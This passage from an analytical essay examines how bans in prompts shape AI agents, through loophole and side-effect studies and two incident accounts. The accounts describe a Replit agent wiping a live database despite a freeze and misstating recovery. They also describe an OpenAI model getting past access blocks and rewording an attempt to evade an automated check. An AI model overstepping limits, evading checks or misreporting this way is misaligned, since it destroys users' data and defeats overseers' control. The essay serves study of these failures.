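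The first effect makes a positive rule too strict. If a customer who only wants to avoid chips tells the waiter to "serve the soup", the waiter can't serve rice, salad or bread either, and has nothing to serve if the soup runs out. A company that replaces "do not diagnose users" with "refer every medical question to a doctor" forbids its assistant to explain how to read a thermometer. In Askell and Carlsmith's example about professional help, the rule likewise excludes the reply that would have served the user best.

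The second effect makes a positive rule too lax. "When users describe symptoms, give general facts" doesn't forbid a diagnosis, because a reply can give general facts about dizziness and then name the user's condition. A requirement can safely replace a prohibition only if every reply that satisfies the requirement also avoids the forbidden behaviour. "Reply only with the address of the nearest clinic" meets that condition, but it makes the assistant nearly useless.

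Requirements can also conflict where prohibitions wouldn't. A pharmacy's assistant can't follow both "refer every medical question to a doctor" and "answer every question about our products yourself" when a customer asks whether a cough syrup is safe to take with another drug.

A developer can avoid most of these drawbacks by keeping the prohibition and adding the replacement as a default. For example, the developer could write, "Do not diagnose users. Usually, give general facts and suggest a doctor, but you may help in other ways that don't amount to a diagnosis." The prohibition still rules out diagnosis, and the default shows the model which permitted replies to prefer. The principles that OpenAI and Apollo Research used against covert actions have a similar structure, with reasons added.

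Adding a reason to a prompt has a different drawback, because it gives users something to argue with. If the developer writes that the assistant can't diagnose people because it can't examine them, a user can claim to be a doctor who has just examined the patient. Li and colleagues found that reasons made models less likely to misuse their own rules, but they taught those reasons in training, and the pressure to misuse the rules came from the model's situation, not from a persuasive user. If the developer wants no exceptions, they can explain why in the prompt: "We have no way to check who has examined the patient, so this applies to everyone."

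## What does an agent do when one route to its goal is forbidden?

A model's own task can push it towards breaking a prohibition, as a persuasive user can. An agent here is a language model that pursues a goal by taking actions such as running commands, sending emails or editing files, often for hours without a person checking each step. It has habits, as a chat model does, but its goal also makes some permitted actions more valuable than others.

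Suppose a company asks an agent to free up space on a server and tells it, "Do not delete customer records." The agent can see four routes, and its score is the amount of space it frees:

| Route | Score | Destroys the records? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the customer records | 10 | yes |
| Overwrite each record with a blank one | 9 | yes |
| Compress old log files | 4 | no |
| Do nothing | 0 | no |

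An agent that follows the wording and otherwise maximises its score takes the highest-scoring option in A − F. Since F contains only deletion, the agent overwrites the records. The ban lowers its score by one point but doesn't protect the records. An agent that follows the reason for the ban also excludes overwriting, and compresses the log files for 4 points. A developer who measured only the space freed and the number of deletions would prefer the first agent.

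Some agents may treat a prohibition as a penalty to weigh against the benefit of breaking it. If the penalty is c points, deletion is worth 10 − c. An agent that applies the ban only to deletion obeys once c is greater than 1, because overwriting is worth 9. If the ban and its penalty cover both routes, the agent obeys only when c is greater than 6, because its best remaining option is worth 4. An agent gives up more when it follows a ban's purpose, so a developer who closes a loophole may give the agent a stronger incentive to break the rule outright.

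### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, gave the first general statement of this argument in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the explainer website Arbital. If a system rates X as the best option and its developers penalise X, the next-best option may be the one most similar to X that escapes the penalty.

His example is an AI with the goal of making people happy. The programmers discover that it plans to give people heroin, and they penalise this. The AI then plans to give them cocaine, and once the programmers have penalised every known drug, it starts to research a new one. After further penalties, it plans to build a separate machine that administers heroin, then to pay people to administer it, then to run an advertising campaign for heroin. Eventually the AI goes back to harmless good deeds, and the programmers think they have succeeded.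 But it later becomes capable enough to alter people's brains directly, and by then they can no longer change its goal.

Here, a similar option replaces the forbidden one because both score well for the same reason, which is not why people think of a wolf when they hear "not a dog". Whatever made heroin score well also makes cocaine score well, so cocaine replaces heroin. Overwriting the records likewise scores 9 because, like deletion, it frees space by destroying the data.

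The argument applies to a system that searches for actions with certain consequences, so that blocking one action leads it to search for others with the same result. It also assumes a domain too complicated for anyone to list all the similar actions. In noughts and crosses, a developer could ban the centre square and know that no other square is nearly equivalent. Finally, it assumes that the developers haven't fully specified what they value. A chess program has an exact test for winning, so nobody has to keep patching its definition of a good result. The maths problems on which penalties alone worked well also had an exact test for success.

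How far the argument applies also depends on how strongly the agent optimises. One simple way to model this is to combine the agent's habits with its scores:

P(a) ∝ h(a) × e^(k U(a))

Here h(a) is the probability of action a from habit alone, U(a) is its score, k is the strength of optimisation, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose that with deletion ruled out, habit alone would lead the agent to compress files 79% of the time, do nothing 20% of the time, and overwrite records 1% of the time. The probabilities in per cent are then:

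| k | Overwrite records | Compress files | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 79 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 13 | 84 | 3 |
| 1 | 65 | 35 | less than 1 |
| 2 | more than 99 | less than 1 | less than 1 |

The goal mostly makes the agent less idle when k is 0.5, but when k is 2, good habits have little effect. A model trained only to imitate human text should be near the top of this table, and reinforcement learning that rewards success on hard tasks probably moves it down.

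In a reply under the article, another alignment researcher argued that nobody sensible would build a system that maximises something and then patch it with penalties, because that design is unworkable for many other reasons. Yudkowsky answered that he expects advanced agents to end up searching for a maximum of some kind whatever their design, and offered to make the article's dependence on this assumption clearer. His remedy is to limit agents to approved strategies instead of allowing everything that isn't on a blacklist. This replaces a prohibition with a requirement, so it also excludes good options that nobody thought to approve.

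### Knowing the purpose and following it

Arbital argues that "do this, but not in a weird, low-value way" is a much more complicated instruction than it sounds, because "low-value" depends on a vast amount of information about what people care about. A few labelled examples are unlikely to convey it all. One reply is that a language model doesn't have to learn this from the examples. It has already read a huge amount of human writing, including many complaints about people who obeyed only the letter of a rule, and may recognise that blanking a record is as bad as deleting it.

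*Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) examines cases in which a rule's text and purpose conflict. For example, someone who wears brand-new shoes indoors may break the text of a rule against shoes without defeating its purpose of keeping the floor clean. The paper describes earlier studies in which language models' judgments about whether someone had broken a rule correlated very highly with people's. The models also distinguished between breaking a rule outright and exploiting a loophole in it.

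An agent can recognise a purpose and still choose the loophole. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told models to keep as many of their possessions as possible while complying with a user's requests. The user then asked for "some" of them, such as some gold rings. Llama-3.1-70B gave away exactly one in 318 of 480 trials (66%). When asked separately whether the user wanted one or more than one, it answered correctly every time. Gemini 2.0 Flash also exploited the loophole, giving away one object even when it had 10,000.

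In another experiment, the models had to apply tax rules of the form "A and B or C", whose results depend on how the reader groups the conditions. Each case appeared twice with the tax rates swapped, so a model that always grouped the conditions the same way would get a lower tax in one version and a higher tax in the other. Qwen-2.5-72B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to switch to whichever grouping meant less tax.

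These results don't show that the models developed selfish aims of their own, because the prompt gave them the goal. Giving away one ring was arguably the best way to satisfy both instructions. The models are also old, and several others, including small ones trained to reason at length, usually gave away more than one object. Still, the experiment distinguishes understanding a prohibition's purpose from using that understanding to choose what to do, which people often conflate. The reply to Yudkowsky requires the latter, and accurate answers about the purpose don't establish it. Training models on the reasons for prohibitions may help, although later training can override it.

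### Side effects that nobody listed

In the server example, the company knew what it wanted to protect, but an agent can also cause harm that nobody thought to forbid. If it has to carry a box across a room, it might break a vase, knock over a lamp or let the cat out. A developer can ban each of these, but has to add to the list for every new room.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier models on 201 tasks each, involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of runs, the agent took an action that the user hadn't authorised, such as contacting the wrong person or changing the wrong item. The rate was 38.8% when the request was ambiguous and averaged 8.4% on the other tasks. It also varied by a factor of 4.7 between models with similar task success rates, so a model's success rate is a poor guide to how often it takes unauthorised actions.

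Impact penalties replace the list of bans with a general cost for changing the world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's reward at each step as

r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1})

where r is the ordinary reward for taking action a_t in state s_t, and s_{t+1} is the state that results. The baseline s′_{t+1} is a state to compare it with, d measures how far apart the two are, and β sets the strength of the penalty. According to Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, the approach relies on the idea that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so large changes are usually bad.

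For the server, suppose that destroying the records counts as an impact of 10, compressing the logs as 1, and doing nothing as 0. With β = 1, deleting the records is worth 0, overwriting them −1, compressing the logs 3, and doing nothing 0. The agent therefore compresses the logs, although no rule mentions deleting or overwriting anything. If the penalty is too weak (β below 2/3), the agent still deletes the records, and if it is too strong (β above 4), the agent does nothing.

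Choosing a baseline is harder. Krakovna and colleagues tested several in simple grid worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal square. If the baseline is the starting state, eating the sushi counts as an irreversible change, so the agent has a reason to take the sushi away from the customer. In another, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off the end of a belt. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent done nothing, the vase is broken in the baseline, so the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

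A third option is to compare the result of each action with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only that action. This "stepwise" baseline removed both problems in the grid worlds, provided that the calculation also included delayed effects. But Lindner and colleagues point out that it removes good incentives too. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. The agent receives the penalty for the vase as soon as it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't cancel the penalty. They conclude that researchers still need a baseline that encourages agents to clean up after themselves without encouraging them to undo their work.

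Two of these baselines also assume that doing nothing is safe, which is false for an agent driving on a motorway or for the payment assistant halfway through a transfer. So a designer who uses an impact penalty doesn't have to list what is forbidden, but still has to decide what the agent should have done instead.

Language-model agents now have cruder safeguards of the same kind. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes programs that block hard-to-reverse actions or give each action only the access it needs. A widely used standard for connecting models to tools also lets developers label a tool as read-only or destructive, though the label is only advisory. The same paper reports on small agents trained partly on examples of actions they must not take. None of them learned to ask which contact the user meant when a new task left this unclear.

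### Misread, lost track or outweighed?

When an agent does something forbidden, it may have misread the prohibition, lost track of it during a long task, or given it less weight than the goal. An investigator could test these explanations by rerunning the agent from just before the breach. Clarifying what the prohibition covers should help if the agent misread it, and repeating the prohibition should help if the agent lost track of it. If the agent gave the goal more weight, reducing the pressure to achieve the goal should help more than clarifying or repeating the prohibition.

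Some benchmarks vary one of these conditions. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) found that agents planning trips kept fewer constraints when the task was longer or the tools were unreliable. Compliance with the user's explicit requirements fell more than compliance with commonsense ones, so an itinerary could look sensible and still ignore the user's requests. Longer tasks would have this effect if agents lose track of the constraints, but a failing tool also makes the constraints harder to follow. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) keeps the tools, files and constraints the same and changes only the pressure. One version of each prompt orders the agent to achieve a result, and the other only says that a lot depends on the result. An agent that breaks the constraints in the second version can't merely be following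 an order to achieve the result.

Public incidents rarely come with such comparisons. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. Fortune (2025) reports that he had declared a "code and action freeze" to prevent changes to the live system. The agent's instructions included "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. The agent still ran a command that wiped the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, although he could, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

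The agent probably didn't misread the instruction, since a ban on all changes plainly covers wiping a database. It may have mistaken the live data for test data. SaaStr says the app's test and live versions shared a single database, which Lemkin hadn't realised. That mistake would help explain the damage, but the agent would still have needed permission even to wipe test data.

It is harder to say whether the agent lost track of the rule. Hackaday (2025) quotes the agent afterwards citing the instruction file and the rule it had broken, so it could retrieve the rule when asked, but that doesn't show the rule influenced it when it ran the command. Lemkin also said he had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters, but it isn't clear which act the warnings were about. SaaStr connects them with the freeze, whereas The Register quotes the remark just after describing a different problem,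 a database of 4,000 fictional people.

The evidence that the agent judged a repair more important than the freeze comes from its own explanation that it "panicked" when database queries returned nothing. An apparent fault could well have made a repair seem more urgent. But the agent gave this explanation afterwards, to an angry user. Goedecke, in *Do not yell at the language model*, notes that Lemkin pressed it very hard and even had it write an apology letter. The agent had also just been wrong about whether he could recover the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised a review "to determine exactly what happened", NDTV reported. The press accounts rest mainly on Lemkin's posts and the agent's answers, which can't show whether the agent lost track of the freeze or judged a repair more important.

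Replit's main remedy, which didn't depend on the answer, was to begin separating test databases from live ones, so that an agent working on the test version can't reach the live data. In the earlier notation, this removes the harmful option from A instead of adding it to F. Lemkin had complained that Replit gave him no way to enforce a freeze, and The Register reports that the agent broke another freeze seconds after he posted the complaint.

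### When the barrier doesn't hold

Removing an option works only if the agent can't restore it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods. In one evaluation, it entered a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit them publicly on GitHub. The model found a real improvement and posted it on GitHub after spending about an hour getting past restrictions meant to block outside access. Earlier models had given up on that step. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the idea and used it.

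The Slack instruction is an unusually clear prohibition, since "only" rules out everywhere else. The model might have misread it as covering progress reports but not the contest entry. It might have forgotten the instruction, since OpenAI says that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. Or it might have remembered the instruction and treated the contest's rules as more important. OpenAI doesn't publish the model's reasoning for this case, so the record doesn't show which explanation is correct.

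The model had evidently noticed that its access was blocked, since it spent an hour looking for a way around the barrier. Forgetting the Slack instruction could explain why it tried to post publicly, but not why it treated the block as something to overcome. It may have taken the block for a technical fault, or recognised it as a limit and continued anyway.

OpenAI reports a second incident with a more informative record. While trying to solve a problem, the model attempted to obtain other systems' private solutions, and an automated check blocked it. The model then changed its attempt slightly to escape the check, and wrote in its reasoning and in its comments to the user that this was the purpose. It had not misread the check or lost track of it, so the best explanation is that it gave the check less weight than the goal. The incident is also close to Yudkowsky's prediction, because the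 second attempt differed from the first mainly in the feature that the check had detected.

OpenAI paused access to the model and made several changes before restoring it. It trained the model to remember instructions better and says, without giving figures, that this kept the model aligned over longer runs. That suggests some of the failures happened because the model had lost track of its instructions. Better memory wouldn't have prevented the second incident. For cases like that, OpenAI added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be minor.
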